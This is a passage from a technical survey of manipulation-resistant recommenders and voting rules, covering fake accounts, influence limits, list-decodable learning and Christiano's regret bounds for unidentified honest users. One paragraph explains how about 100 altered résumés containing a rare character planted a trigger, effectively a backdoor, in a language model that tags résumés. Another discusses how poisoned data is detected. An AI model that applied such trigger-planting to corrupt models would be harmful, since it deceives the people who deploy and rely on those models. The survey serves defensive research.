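Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, give a version for a manager who wants the best items from a large collection, such as the top tenth of 1,000 submissions. Let r*ⱼ be the true quality of item j, from 0 to 1, T* the set of the best items, and T an equally large set that the system selects. If each set has K items,

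harm = (1/K) · ( Σ r*ⱼ over T* − Σ r*ⱼ over T ).

If the best 100 submissions have an average quality of 0.90 and the selected 100 have an average of 0.85, the harm is 0.05.

The "true" quality in this theorem is the rating that the manager would give on average. That is reasonable when a teacher marks homework. But on a film site, recommendations for every user would be judged by one employee's taste, so the system could satisfy the guarantee while recommending films that most users dislike.

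### The best result for the honest users

A marketplace may care less about its scores than about what happens to the people who follow them. In Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, users take turns choosing among a fixed set of options, and each then sees how well every option would have done. For a group H of honest users,

regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x),

where both sums run over the rounds in which a member of H had to choose. Here xₜ is the option that the user took in round t, and ℓₜ(x) is the loss that option x would have caused, from −1 to 1. The second sum is the loss from the single option that would have served the group best. Losses that manipulators report do not enter the formula.

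This baseline suits repeated decisions whose results people can judge for themselves. It can mislead when members of the group want different things. Suppose 90 honest users like option A and dislike option B, while ten have the opposite preference. Always choosing A gives zero regret for the group of 100, even though the ten get the option they dislike every time. Christiano therefore proves a bound for every possible group H, including the group of ten. Regret can also be low when all the options are bad, or when people sincerely enjoy something that harms them later.

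### The preference of a legitimate electorate

Sometimes the output is supposed to express what a group of people want, as when a forum's members decide which posts to remove. If N people are entitled to a say, with preferences v₁, …, v_N, the harm is

harm = d(A(Y, Z), F(v₁, …, v_N)),

where F is an agreed voting rule such as the median. Machine learning researchers rarely write this baseline down, but some appeal to the idea behind it. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), for instance, calls for algorithms that serve the "majority interests of consumers". It would also fit votes on how a chatbot should behave towards everyone.

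The people who supply data are seldom the whole electorate. Suppose a forum has 100 members, 60 of whom would keep a certain post. Only 20 vote, and 12 of them vote to remove it. The votes are all honest and the result reflects them correctly, but it goes against what most members want. No defence against fake accounts can prevent this kind of harm. The site also has to decide who belongs to the electorate and which F to use. The majority may be misinformed, or may be deciding something that mainly affects other people.

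### Who counts as honest

Three of the four formulas refer to honest data or honest users, or to a list of people entitled to take part. The theorems behind them use "honest" in different senses. Christiano's honest users report their own results truthfully, whatever their tastes. In Yan and Van Roy's model, each honest profile comes from a distinct person, while manipulators create identities. Steinhardt and colleagues call raters reliable if their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent, though a weaker condition is enough: reliable raters put the items in roughly the same order as the manager. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) assumes that honest users reliably follow the system's protocol, and warns that one who tries to lie cleverly may accidentally destroy value.

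A paid reviewer with one account is a real person but not a truthful reporter. If an enthusiast truthfully rates a film from three accounts, all three are truthful reporters, though they belong to one person. Someone who sincerely loves films that the manager hates is a real person and a truthful reporter, but is unreliable in Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar's sense.

The choice of baseline matters when users are sincere but misinformed. Suppose 60 of 100 people rate a supplement highly because they believe a false claim that it cures colds. If "honest" means reporting what one believes, their ratings belong in Y, and a system that repeats their opinion does no harm by the first baseline but a lot of harm when compared with the truth. Because their errors come from one shared belief, they are not independent, so these 60 count as adversaries in the theorem on reliable raters. The theorem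 can still apply if the other 40 are reliable, since it does not require a majority. But if the manager also believes the claim, the manager's mistaken rating counts as the "truth", and the system can meet the guarantee while repeating the mistake.

Software cannot distinguish poisoned data from real minority data by looking for unusual examples. Some training methods try to improve accuracy for small groups by finding under-represented examples and giving them more weight. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that these methods often identified between 98.2% and 100% of the poisoned examples as a minority group, a higher rate than for the real minority. A filter that deletes unusual records risks the opposite error of removing data from sincere people with rare tastes.

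### Genuine users who coordinate

Real people can also agree on what data to supply, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how millions of fans already work out how platforms' algorithms behave and organise joint efforts to influence them.

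*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a share of the population who change their data by a common plan. The company then learns from a mixture of original and changed data, as in Huber's contamination model. The researchers tested such plans on almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés, which a language model tagged with IT skills. Participants put an unusual character into their résumés and changed the skill label, so that the model would learn to connect the character with the new label. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. When participants could change the text but not the label, they needed a few hundred.

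A security engineer would call this a backdoor, and it is mathematically the same as one. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the participants are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's.

The case for calling the users honest is stronger in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists and changing nothing else. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a public collection of Spotify playlists. Placing the song directly before a popular one or directly after a rare one worked best. With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations could be up to 25 times its share of the training data. This was 40 times what an average song with the same number of appearances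 received. Other recommendations stayed largely the same.

Whether the fans harmed the system depends on the baseline:

- **Output without the fake data.** If the fans count as honest, there is no fake data and no distortion. If they count as manipulators, every extra recommendation is distortion.
- **Objective truth.** No fact settles how often a service should recommend a song.
- **Best result for the honest users.** The harm depends on whether other listeners enjoy the song more than the ones it replaced.
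- **Preference of the electorate.** If each playlist should have an equal say, the fans have up to 25 times their fair share of influence.

The equal-say comparison seems the most useful here, because it separates the fans' right to take part from the extra influence they gained by choosing where to put the song. Other cases need a different test. *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) reports a simulation in which a "data strike" by 30% of users halved a film recommender's accuracy. All the remaining data was honest, so comparison with a baseline that only removes fake records would show no harm.

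Genuine groups can also interfere with each other. According to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), the success rate of a group that almost always succeeded alone could fall to nearly 25% when a second group was active. The output "without manipulation" for one group then still reflects the other group's campaign.

Defences against fakes tend to restrict these groups as well. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. On four datasets, groups needed more members to succeed when privacy was stricter. Rules against coordination are even less selective. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), which examines document collections that language models search for answers, the only threshold that stopped every coordinated upload also flagged every legitimate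 batch of documents on a single topic. Coordination is also not a reliable sign of false data. In simulations in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), a test for coordinated accounts perfectly identified fixed teams whose ratings were clean, while a test for distorted ratings did no better than chance on them.

### When most of the data is untrusted

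If fewer than half the users are honest, a site may not be able to identify the right answer even after it has decided what "honest" means. Suppose 300 people rate a hotel. One hundred give it about 2 out of 10, another hundred about 5, and the rest about 8. The site knows that at least a third of them are honest and that the honest raters broadly agree. Any of the three groups could be the honest one, and the site would publish the same score in each case because the data would be the same. That score must be at least 3 points away from 2 or from 8, so it could be wrong by about 3 points or more.

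The site can still guarantee that the list "2, 5, 8" contains the right answer. Two entries would not be enough, because the omitted answer might be the right one. More than three are unnecessary, because a credible answer needs the support of 100 raters and 300 people form only three such groups.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turns this idea into a general method called list-decodable learning. A share α of the data comes from the population of interest, and the rest can be anything. The learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate to within a stated error. For estimating an average, the list needs only about 1/α entries. Fake records that resemble the genuine ones can shift the accurate answer only a little, and those that differ a lot form a separate cluster with its own entry on the list.

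This works only if the honest data has some structure. If its spread in every direction is at most σ, and a fraction α of all the data is honest, the error is guaranteed to be at most of order σ·√(log(2/α)/α). This bound is about ten times larger when 1% of the data is honest than when a third is. A single answer is enough when at least 51% of the data is honest.

The site can then use a little trusted data to choose an answer from the list. If an inspector visits the hotel and scores it 5.2, the site can discard 2 and 8. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. They expect the number of trusted records needed to choose among m candidates to grow only like log m, so a list of 1,000 would need about three times as many as a list of ten. The final answer can be no better than the best entry on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that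 earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, which made the semi-verified answer inaccurate.

Steinhardt and colleagues use the same approach for the manager who wants the best items. The reliable raters form one large cluster, and at most 1/α clusters can be that large, so the manager rates a few items to see which cluster agrees with those ratings. The manager needs these ratings when reliable raters are a minority, because attackers could behave exactly like the reliable raters except for giving the high scores to different items.

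The number of ratings each person must give does not grow with the number of raters, but it can be very large. To find the top tenth of items with an error of 0.1 when a third of the raters are reliable, the theorem's formula gives 2.7 million ratings per rater, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say this number can probably be reduced. The formula for the manager's own ratings gives several thousand, which they show is close to the minimum.

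Trusted data resolves the ambiguity in favour of whoever supplies it. An inspector is a sensible judge if one group of hotel guests is lying, another is mistaken and the third is right. But if the groups are business travellers, families and backpackers who all report sincerely, the inspector's score only selects the group that shares the inspector's tastes, and the method treats the other 200 guests as noise. A personalised recommender can avoid this by using each user's ratings as the trusted data, so that a backpacker sees a score of 8 and a business traveller sees 2. Yan and Van Roy's bound shrinks as n grows for much the same reason, because each product the user rates gives the system more evidence about which part of the data to rely on.

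## Limiting how much each account can change the result

A personalised recommender can also use a person's own ratings to decide how much weight to give other accounts' ratings. If an account's past ratings have helped to predict what this person likes, its next rating can count for more, while a new account's ratings count for very little. A rule like this is an influence limit, a bound on how far one account can move the system's output. The site doesn't have to identify the fake accounts or assume that most accounts are honest.

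### Influence that accounts have to earn

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, described one such rule in 2008, the Influence Limiter. They took the idea from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose money according to whether each trade moved the market's forecast towards what then happened or away from it. The Influence Limiter keeps a separate record of each account for each target user, the person who receives the recommendations. It works in four steps:

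1. The system predicts how much the target will like an item, using the ratings that have already come in.
2. When another account rates the item, the system works out how far this rating would move the prediction, and how much the error would grow if the target turned out to disagree.
3. It shrinks the move until that worst-case harm is no larger than the account's allowance.
4. If the target later rates the item, the system adds to the allowance the amount by which the move reduced the error, or subtracts the amount by which it increased the error.

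Every account starts with an allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept from them. For example, if n = 1,000 and c = 10, the starting allowance is 0.01.

Suppose predictions run from 0 (dislike) to 1 (like), and the system measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the target's actual rating. The prediction for an item is 0.5, and a new account's rating would raise it to 0.9. If the target dislikes the item, that change raises the error from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase 56 times as large as the allowance covers. The system therefore raises the prediction only to about 0.51. If the target likes the item, the error falls by about 0.01 and the allowance nearly doubles. The table shows what happens if this situation repeats and the account is right every time.

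| Correct ratings so far | Allowance | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

After seven correct ratings, the account has full influence. If it then lies about an item the target dislikes, it does 0.56 of harm, and its allowance drops to about 0.07. It can keep lying until the allowance is used up. By then it will have done about 0.63 of harm and 0.62 of good, so the net harm is 0.01, which equals its starting allowance.

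Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake accounts cannot cause more than c total damage across all items. The Influence Limiter meets this definition because each account's net damage is at most c/n. The proof makes mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy but none about how many raters are honest. Resnick and Sami add that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

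The bound applies to the total across items, so an attacker can gain influence by rating items he doesn't care about, then use it on the one he does. Resnick and Sami accept this because it lets good raters gain influence over time, which a fixed limit per item would prevent. For the target user, seven slightly better predictions roughly offset one bad one, but they don't compensate a merchant whose product lost its place because of the bad prediction.

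The damage measure also counts only the immediate change in the prediction, not the effect on later predictions. Suppose a fake account's ratings cause the algorithm to wrongly treat an honest user's taste as the opposite of the target's. When the honest user next praises something, the prediction moves the wrong way, and the Influence Limiter subtracts the harm from the honest user's allowance. Traders in prediction markets can also mislead those who trade after them, but Resnick and Sami consider the danger greater for recommenders, because these typically apply a well-known algorithm to the ratings and an attacker can easily work out in advance what a rating will do. They left a defence against this to future work.

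### Why no useful recommender withstands unlimited fake accounts

An honest newcomer starts with the same small allowance as a fake account, which raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. In the example above, the system made only partial use of the newcomer's first seven ratings, although all were correct. If the starting allowance were a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, the newcomer would need 14 correct ratings to reach full influence. That is only twice the delay, because a small allowance nearly doubles with each correct rating.

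Resnick and Sami prove a general version of this. The Influence Limiter discards information of order at most log(n/c) from each honest rater, in total over all the items they rate. They also prove that, in the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard information of order log(n/c) from every honest rater. Another design could therefore improve on the Influence Limiter only by a constant factor.

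The lower bound comes from attackers who rate at random. If someone opens 1,000 accounts and has each flip a coin between "like" and "dislike", about eight will rate their first seven items correctly. With a million accounts, about 7,800 will, and one could easily be right 20 times in a row. Because these ratings are random, each account's next one is as likely to do harm as good. The recommender has to restrict these accounts, but it cannot tell them apart from honest, well-informed raters with the same record, so it has to restrict those raters too. The more fake accounts it has to withstand, the longer a record must be before it is evidence that a rater is well informed.

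As n grows without limit, so does log(n/c), and the recommender has to discard all the information from genuine raters. No useful recommender can therefore be robust to an unlimited number of fake accounts. But log(n/c) grows slowly. With c = 10, planning for a million fakes instead of 1,000 multiplies it by only 2.5. This increase matters little to someone who rates hundreds of films, but someone who rates ten items a year may never gain full influence.

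The guarantee for DSybil, a recommender from 2009, still depends on a limit on how many fake accounts vote on any one item, although Yu, Shi and colleagues state in *DSybil* that the system can withstand an unlimited number over time. They prove that the expected number of bad items a user consumes is at most of order D·log M, where M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes together cover most of the good items, say 60%.

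To keep M finite, DSybil makes accounts solve computational puzzles once an item has too many votes. If each account must spend one minute of computing time a week, an attacker with a million hijacked computers can run about ten billion accounts. DSybil also stops giving out trust when a user already gets enough help from accounts they trust, so fake accounts gain no trust by agreeing with everyone about items that are easy to judge.

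Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, a news-sharing site where users voted for stories and, according to Resnick and Sami, people could buy votes. About 12% of recommendations were bad when each story had up to ten billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. If the user had been using DSybil for a month before the attack began, about 4% were bad. These results depend on D being small, and it was small because a few very active honest users had voted for much of the good material. DSybil also needs the user to report whether each item was good, and it handles only items that are either good or bad.

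### The same small limit for every account

A site that publishes one score for everybody has no target user whose later ratings could settle which accounts were right. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, give every account the same fixed limit instead. They call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each score by at most L. In symbols, for every set of ratings θ, every voter n and every item a,

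|Voteₐ(θ) − Voteₐ(θ₋ₙ)| ≤ L,

where θ₋ₙ is the same set of ratings without voter n's. Removing the fake accounts one at a time shows that F of them can move a score by at most F·L from what it would have been without them. This holds even if most of an item's raters are fake. Allouah and colleagues wanted that because voting on large sites is sparse, meaning that most people rate only a few items, and some items may have no honest raters at all.

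The mean and the median both fail in that situation. Suppose an item with no ratings has a default score of 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. A single fake rating of 10 raises both the mean and the median to 10. Each rule is resilient on this scale only with L = 10, half the width of the scale, and that guarantee is too weak to be useful. If the scale has no limits, one voter can move the mean to any value by reporting a sufficiently extreme number.

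One account among N can move the mean by at most 20/N, so the mean becomes safer as the number of ratings grows. A single account may still be able to move the median a lot, even when there are many ratings. If 5,000 people rate an item 0 and another 5,000 rate it 10, the median is 5 by the usual convention, and one more rating of 10 raises it to 10.

Allouah and colleagues' replacement is the quadratically regularised median. It adds a penalty for moving away from zero to the total distance that the ordinary median minimises, and publishes the z that minimises

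z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|.

This expression reaches its minimum where its slope changes from negative to positive. Each rating below z adds 1 to the slope, each rating above z subtracts 1, and the penalty adds z/L. Every voter therefore pulls on the score with the same force, however extreme their rating, while the penalty pulls the score towards zero with a force proportional to its distance from zero.

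For the five honest raters who give 0 and the m fake accounts that give 10, the slope between 0 and 10 is z/L + 5 − m. If m is 5 or less, the slope is positive throughout this range and the minimum is at 0. Otherwise the slope is zero at

z = L(m − 5),

until z reaches 10 and stops there. With L = 0.1, the score is 0.1(m − 5).

| Fake accounts (m) | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
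| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.45 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 8.33 | 10 | 2 |
| 105 | 9.55 | 10 | 10 |

The general proof uses the same two facts. Removing a voter changes the slope by at most 1 at any point, and the penalty makes the slope rise by at least 1/L for each unit increase in z. The minimum therefore cannot move by more than L.

The spring also holds back honest ratings. If 20 enthusiasts give an item 10 and nobody else rates it, its score is only 2. It would reach 10 only if 100 enthusiasts rated it. An item that 60 people rate 4 scores the full 4, so it ranks above the item the 20 enthusiasts rated 10. When L is small, the scores of rarely rated items mostly reflect how many people rated them. A larger L reduces this problem but lets each fake account change scores more. Setting L close to zero makes the system robust only because it ignores its users and gives every item a score of almost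 zero.

Lipschitz resilience and (n, c)-robustness protect against different attacks. On a site with 10,000 items, one account could move every score by 0.1 without violating Lipschitz resilience, for a total of 1,000 points. Lipschitz resilience also doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same, because a change of 0.1 can swap two items whose scores are 0.05 apart. The Influence Limiter caps the total damage an account can do, but an account with a long record can still change a single prediction a great deal.

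### Combining ratings from people who use the scale differently

Some people rate more harshly than others, which the discussion so far has ignored. If each person rates only a few items, an item's score can depend on who happened to rate it. Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a second property, sparse unanimity. Suppose all voters agree about the items' true scores, but each rates only some of the items and uses a personal scale. A sparsely unanimous rule recovers the true scores, up to the choice of zero and unit, if two conditions hold. First, any two voters must have both rated some pair of items, with neither voter giving the two items the same score. Second, every item must have at least N₀ raters, where N₀ may depend on the true scores but not on who rated what.

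Rescaling each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then combining them item by item can erase real differences between items. Suppose the true scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and every voter rates the first two items and one other. After rescaling, that other item always gets a 1, so the tenth item and the thousandth tie. Allouah and colleagues prove that any reasonable method that rescales each voter's ratings separately has the same problem.

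The Mehestan algorithm compares voters with each other. In this example, the first two items are 1/9 apart after rescaling for a voter who also rated the tenth item, but 1/999 apart for a voter who also rated the thousandth, so the second voter's scale must be stretched by a factor of 111 to match the first's. Mehestan calculates such a factor for every pair of voters whose ratings can be compared this way, then combines the factors into one for each voter. It then aligns the voters' zero points in a similar way and takes the regularised median of the adjusted ratings for each item.

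A fake voter could exploit these comparisons by choosing ratings that shrink an opponent's scale to almost nothing, so that Mehestan would treat the opponent as indifferent. To prevent this, Mehestan also limits each voter's influence on the scales. It combines the suggestions with a clipped mean, which pulls extreme values in to a set distance from their regularised median before averaging. The distance increases with the number of voters, so with enough voters the result is the ordinary mean. Each stage uses a limit of L/7, and one voter's total effect on a score is at most L.

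Mehestan is sparsely unanimous with

N₀ = (8/L) · (largest gap / smallest gap)²,

where the gaps are the differences between unequal true scores. For four items with true scores −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ratio is 4. With L = 0.1, each item then needs 1,280 raters. If the largest gap is 100 times the smallest, each item needs 800,000. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could manage with fewer.

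The experiments on Mehestan used artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items. In the tests with attackers, honest voters rated about 8% of the items, while malicious voters rated all of them. With L = 0.1, Mehestan recovered the true scores better under attack than it did with no limit, and lost only a little accuracy when nobody attacked. When ratings were extremely scarce, the simpler method of rescaling each voter separately and taking medians did better than Mehestan, because too few voters had rated the same items for Mehestan to compare them.

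Unanimity is a weak requirement, since voters on a real site disagree. A stronger one would be to recover any preference shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can do this. The difficulty arises when the vote is close. If 501 voters hold one preference and 500 hold the opposite one, a single voter who changes sides reverses the preference that the rule must recover. But resilience lets this voter move each score by at most 2L: L for leaving one side and L for joining the other. The rule would have to bring all the scores very close together whenever the vote was close, while keeping the right proportions between them.

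### Tournesol and its Solidago software

Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to say which should be recommended more. Its software, Solidago, first gives each account a voting right, based on whether the account's email provider makes it hard to open fake accounts and on which other users vouch for it. It then turns each person's comparisons into scores using a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person's preference between two videos is stronger the further apart the videos' scores are. An adaptation of Mehestan puts these scores on a common scale before Solidago combines them.

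An attacker can get around all these limits by opening more accounts, a weakness that voting rights address. Allouah and colleagues state a more general form of Lipschitz resilience that covers voting rights, in which changing them by a total of W moves each score by at most L·W. For example, if each unverified account had a voting right of 0.02, 1,000 of them would count as 20 full voters and could move a score by at most 2 points when L = 0.1. The protection depends on the process that assigns the rights. If an attacker persuades trusted users to vouch for fake accounts, the attacker gets more voting rights, and the bound on the damage rises in proportion.

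Solidago is in use, and anyone can install it. The package's page, Tournesol's *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance*, identifies it as the software behind the platform and describes how new versions are published automatically once merged into the main code. Tournesol also offers a Firefox extension that adds videos recommended by its contributors to YouTube's home page, with buttons below each one for rating it or comparing it with others. This deployment is small compared with YouTube's own recommender, but the people who see these recommendations chose to install the extension.

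### Differential privacy as an influence limit

Differential privacy, which Solanki and colleagues found makes it harder for groups of users to steer a model, is also an influence limit. It applies to systems whose output is partly random, and it bounds how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Allouah and colleagues use a version that protects whole accounts. For every voter n and every set S of possible results,

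P[Vote(θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Vote(θ₋ₙ) ∈ S].

The standard definition also requires the inequality to hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε means a stricter limit. With ε = 0.1, one account can multiply a probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. If a site would recommend a dangerous charger with probability 1%, one fake account can raise that to at most about 1.1%.

Each further account can multiply the probability by the same factor, so k accounts can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, 20 accounts can change it by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the charger's probability could rise from 1% to 7.4%. With 46 accounts, the bound is above 99%, so it rules out almost nothing. Lipschitz resilience weakens more slowly, because its bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts rather than exponentially.

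Adding Laplace noise with scale L/ε makes any Lipschitz-resilient score differentially private. The average size of the noise is also L/ε, or 1 point if L and ε are both 0.1. In the five-rater example, going from 5 fake accounts to 25 moves the regularised median by 2 points, twice the scale of the noise, which gives the factor of e². Reducing ε to 0.01 would limit those 20 accounts to changing the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.2. But the noise would then average 10 points when scores span only 20, and would probably damage the score more than the attacker would.

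This calculation covers one published score. Allouah and colleagues state their theorem for the full list of scores with the same amount of noise on each, but the standard argument doesn't justify this when one account can affect many items. An account that moves 100 scores by L each could change the probability of a given list by a factor of up to e^(100ε), which is about 22,000 when ε = 0.1. To protect the whole list at the original ε, the site would need to add about 100 times as much noise to each score or cap how many items each account may rate.

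Differential privacy can apply to single records instead of accounts, and the group factor then depends on the number of records. At ε = 0.1, one account with 20 ratings could change a probability by a factor of 7.4.

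## Guaranteeing good outcomes for honest users who cannot be identified

A site can satisfy an influence limit and still give its users bad advice. Christiano's thesis instead requires that the honest users' total loss be almost as low as if they had known each other from the beginning, pooled their data and ignored everyone else. His algorithms come close to this without ever identifying the honest users.

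### Regret for every group at once

Each round of the model is one decision on behalf of one user. In a marketplace, a round begins when someone searches for a product. The system knows which account is searching, and it has M fixed rules, which learning theorists call experts, for choosing a merchant. One rule might be "the cheapest one with at least 100 sales". The system follows one of the rules, and the user reports a loss between −1 for an excellent purchase and 1 for a terrible one. In the simplest version of the problem, called prediction with expert advice, the system also learns what loss every other rule would have caused.

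An unknown set of users, H, reports these losses truthfully. The others can report anything, may coordinate, and may know exactly how the system works. Regret is again H's loss in its own rounds minus the loss H would have had in those rounds under the single best rule.

The bound on this regret holds for every possible H at the same time. Someone checking the system can choose H afterwards, for example all the honest users or only those who care more about price than delivery time. The algorithm doesn't depend on this choice, so its designer never has to define honesty. Honesty matters only for interpreting the result. If the members of H report their real losses, low reported regret means low real regret. The bound also holds for the group of paid reviewers, but it applies only to their reported losses, which are made up.

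The bound applies to a group's total, so one member can do much worse than the average.

### Learning which users each rule suits

The standard algorithm for expert advice gives each rule a weight and chooses which rule to follow with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it raises the weights of rules that did better than average and lowers the others. Manipulators can defeat it by reporting high losses for good rules.

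Dishonest users could do no harm if each good rule were inactive whenever one of them was deciding. Learning theorists already had methods for "sleeping experts", which give advice only in some rounds. A rule's weight stays fixed while it is inactive, and the system does nearly as well as each rule over the rounds in which that rule was active. One could make a copy of every rule for every possible group of users, active only when a member of that group is deciding. The regret would remain acceptable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, and with N users, the 2^N copies of each rule add only about N to that logarithm. But with 1,000 users there would be about 10^301 copies of each rule, far too many to compute.

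Christiano replaces the copies with a second layer of learning. For each rule and each user, the algorithm keeps a number z between 0 and 1, which sets how active the rule is for that user. z falls when the rule does worse than the system's average on that user's reports and rises when it does better.

Suppose rule A picks good merchants, and rule B picks a merchant who pays for reviews. A paid reviewer reports a loss of 1 for A and −1 for B. The algorithm soon makes A inactive for this reviewer, whose further complaints then no longer change A's weight. B gains weight at first, but the algorithm also starts using B for the reviewer's own recommendations, so the average loss in those rounds falls to B's level and B stops gaining weight. After that, more reports from the reviewer have little effect.

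Christiano's 2016 paper gives the simplest form of the proof, which combines the guarantees of the two layers. A rule's advantage is the amount by which it beats the system over T rounds, with each round weighted in proportion to z.

1. No rule's advantage can exceed an amount of order √(T log M), because the first layer does nearly as well as every rule while that rule is active.
2. A rule's advantage is at least what it would have been if the rule had been active for exactly the members of H, minus an amount of order √(TN). The second layer guarantees this, because "active for exactly H" is one of the strategies it competes with.

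H's regret, which is the best rule's advantage over H, is therefore at most of order √(T log M) + √(TN). The result covers every group because neither step uses any fact about H.

Manipulators can also reduce a good rule's weight with reports that look neutral. Suppose their reports make rule A beat the average by one point half the time and fall short by one point the other half. A good round multiplies A's weight by 1 + ε and a bad round multiplies it by 1 − ε, so one of each multiplies it by 1 − ε². With ε = 0.1, A has less than 1% of its weight left after 1,000 rounds. To remedy this, Christiano proposes including the loss when the algorithm sets z, so that A stays active only for users with whom it gains enough to offset the loss.

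So far, the algorithm treats each user separately. To use evidence about which users belong together, it would have to consider all the ways of dividing them into groups. Each division corresponds to a matrix with a row and a column for every user, with entries of 1 where two users share a group and 0 where they don't. If the division is uncertain, the entries are probabilities. Finding the best matrix that comes from real divisions is computationally intractable, so Christiano searches a larger set of matrices. These mainly have to be positive semidefinite, a constraint that standard optimisation software can handle.

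This condition excludes many impossible combinations. If Ann is certainly in Bob's group and Bob is certainly in Carla's, Ann must be in Carla's too. A matrix that keeps both of those pairs together but puts Ann and Carla in different groups has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its determinant is −1, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative determinant.

For 1,000 users, the algorithm then works with about a million entries for each rule instead of 10^301 groups. Some of the matrices it considers match no real division, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every real division is still in the set. Without the condition, the set would be so large that the best achievable regret would be of order √(TN²) instead of √(TN), and the regret per user would rise as the site grew.

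### What it costs not to know who is honest

Let α be the share of users who are manipulative and k the number of decisions per user. Averaged over all users, the extra regret from not knowing H is of order

ηk + α/η,

where η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the system reacts to each report. A higher η makes the system exclude manipulators sooner but also react more to chance. The best choice is η = √(α/k), and the extra regret is then of order √(kα). With α = 0.1 and constants ignored, that is about 1 over ten decisions and about 10 over 1,000, so the cost per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

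The designer has to choose η without knowing α, but a wrong guess does limited harm. For example, planning for 10% manipulators when the actual share is 40% raises the bound by a quarter.

The table compares this with two alternatives for a site with 1,000 rules and 1,000 users, 900 of them honest. It shows total regret per user, again ignoring constants.

| Decisions per user | Each user learns alone | Honest users known in advance | Honest users unknown |
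|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 2.8 | 10 |

Pooling keeps most of its benefit even though one user in ten is trying to sabotage it. But if each user makes only ten decisions, the guarantee allows an average extra loss of 0.1 per decision, which may be too high for a marketplace.

This version of the bound is of no use to small groups. If 100 users share a taste that the other 900 don't, the 900 count as outsiders, whether they are manipulators or honest people with different tastes. After 1,000 decisions each, the bound allows the group a regret of about 300 per member, compared with about 83 if each had learned alone. Christiano's 2016 algorithm does better by learning what share of users each rule suits. If H is a minority with a share β of the users, its regret per member is of order √(k log(1/β)), or about 48 here, plus some smaller terms.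 Some regret of this kind is unavoidable. If the users fall into ten groups with unrelated tastes, each person has to find out which group to learn from, even if somebody else has already sorted all the other users. Pooling therefore helps small groups only if there are many more rules than groups.

### Using friendships to find the honest users faster

Honest people tend to have honest friends, so if a site knows who is connected to whom, the algorithm can favour matrices that put friends in the same group. Evidence about one account then also affects the algorithm's estimates for that account's friends. This lets Christiano replace α in the regret bound with α_E, the share of honest users' friendships that are with people outside H. He expects α_E to be far smaller than α, and calls the resulting bound meaningful even when each user makes only one decision.

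The full theorem has a second term that matters in practice. If every user has d friends, the extra regret per user is of order

√(k(α_E + (log d)/d)).

Suppose 10% of users are manipulative but only 0.1% of honest users' friendships are with them. Ignoring constants, the extra regret over ten decisions is then as follows.

| Friends per user | Extra regret per user |
|---|---|
| No graph | 1.0 |
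| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

When each person has ten friends, the bound is worse than the one that ignores friendships. A term of about 1/d is unavoidable. If the graph consists of separate clusters of d friends and only one person in each cluster ever uses the site, the friendships provide no information about those users. Christiano leaves open whether a better algorithm could remove the logarithm.

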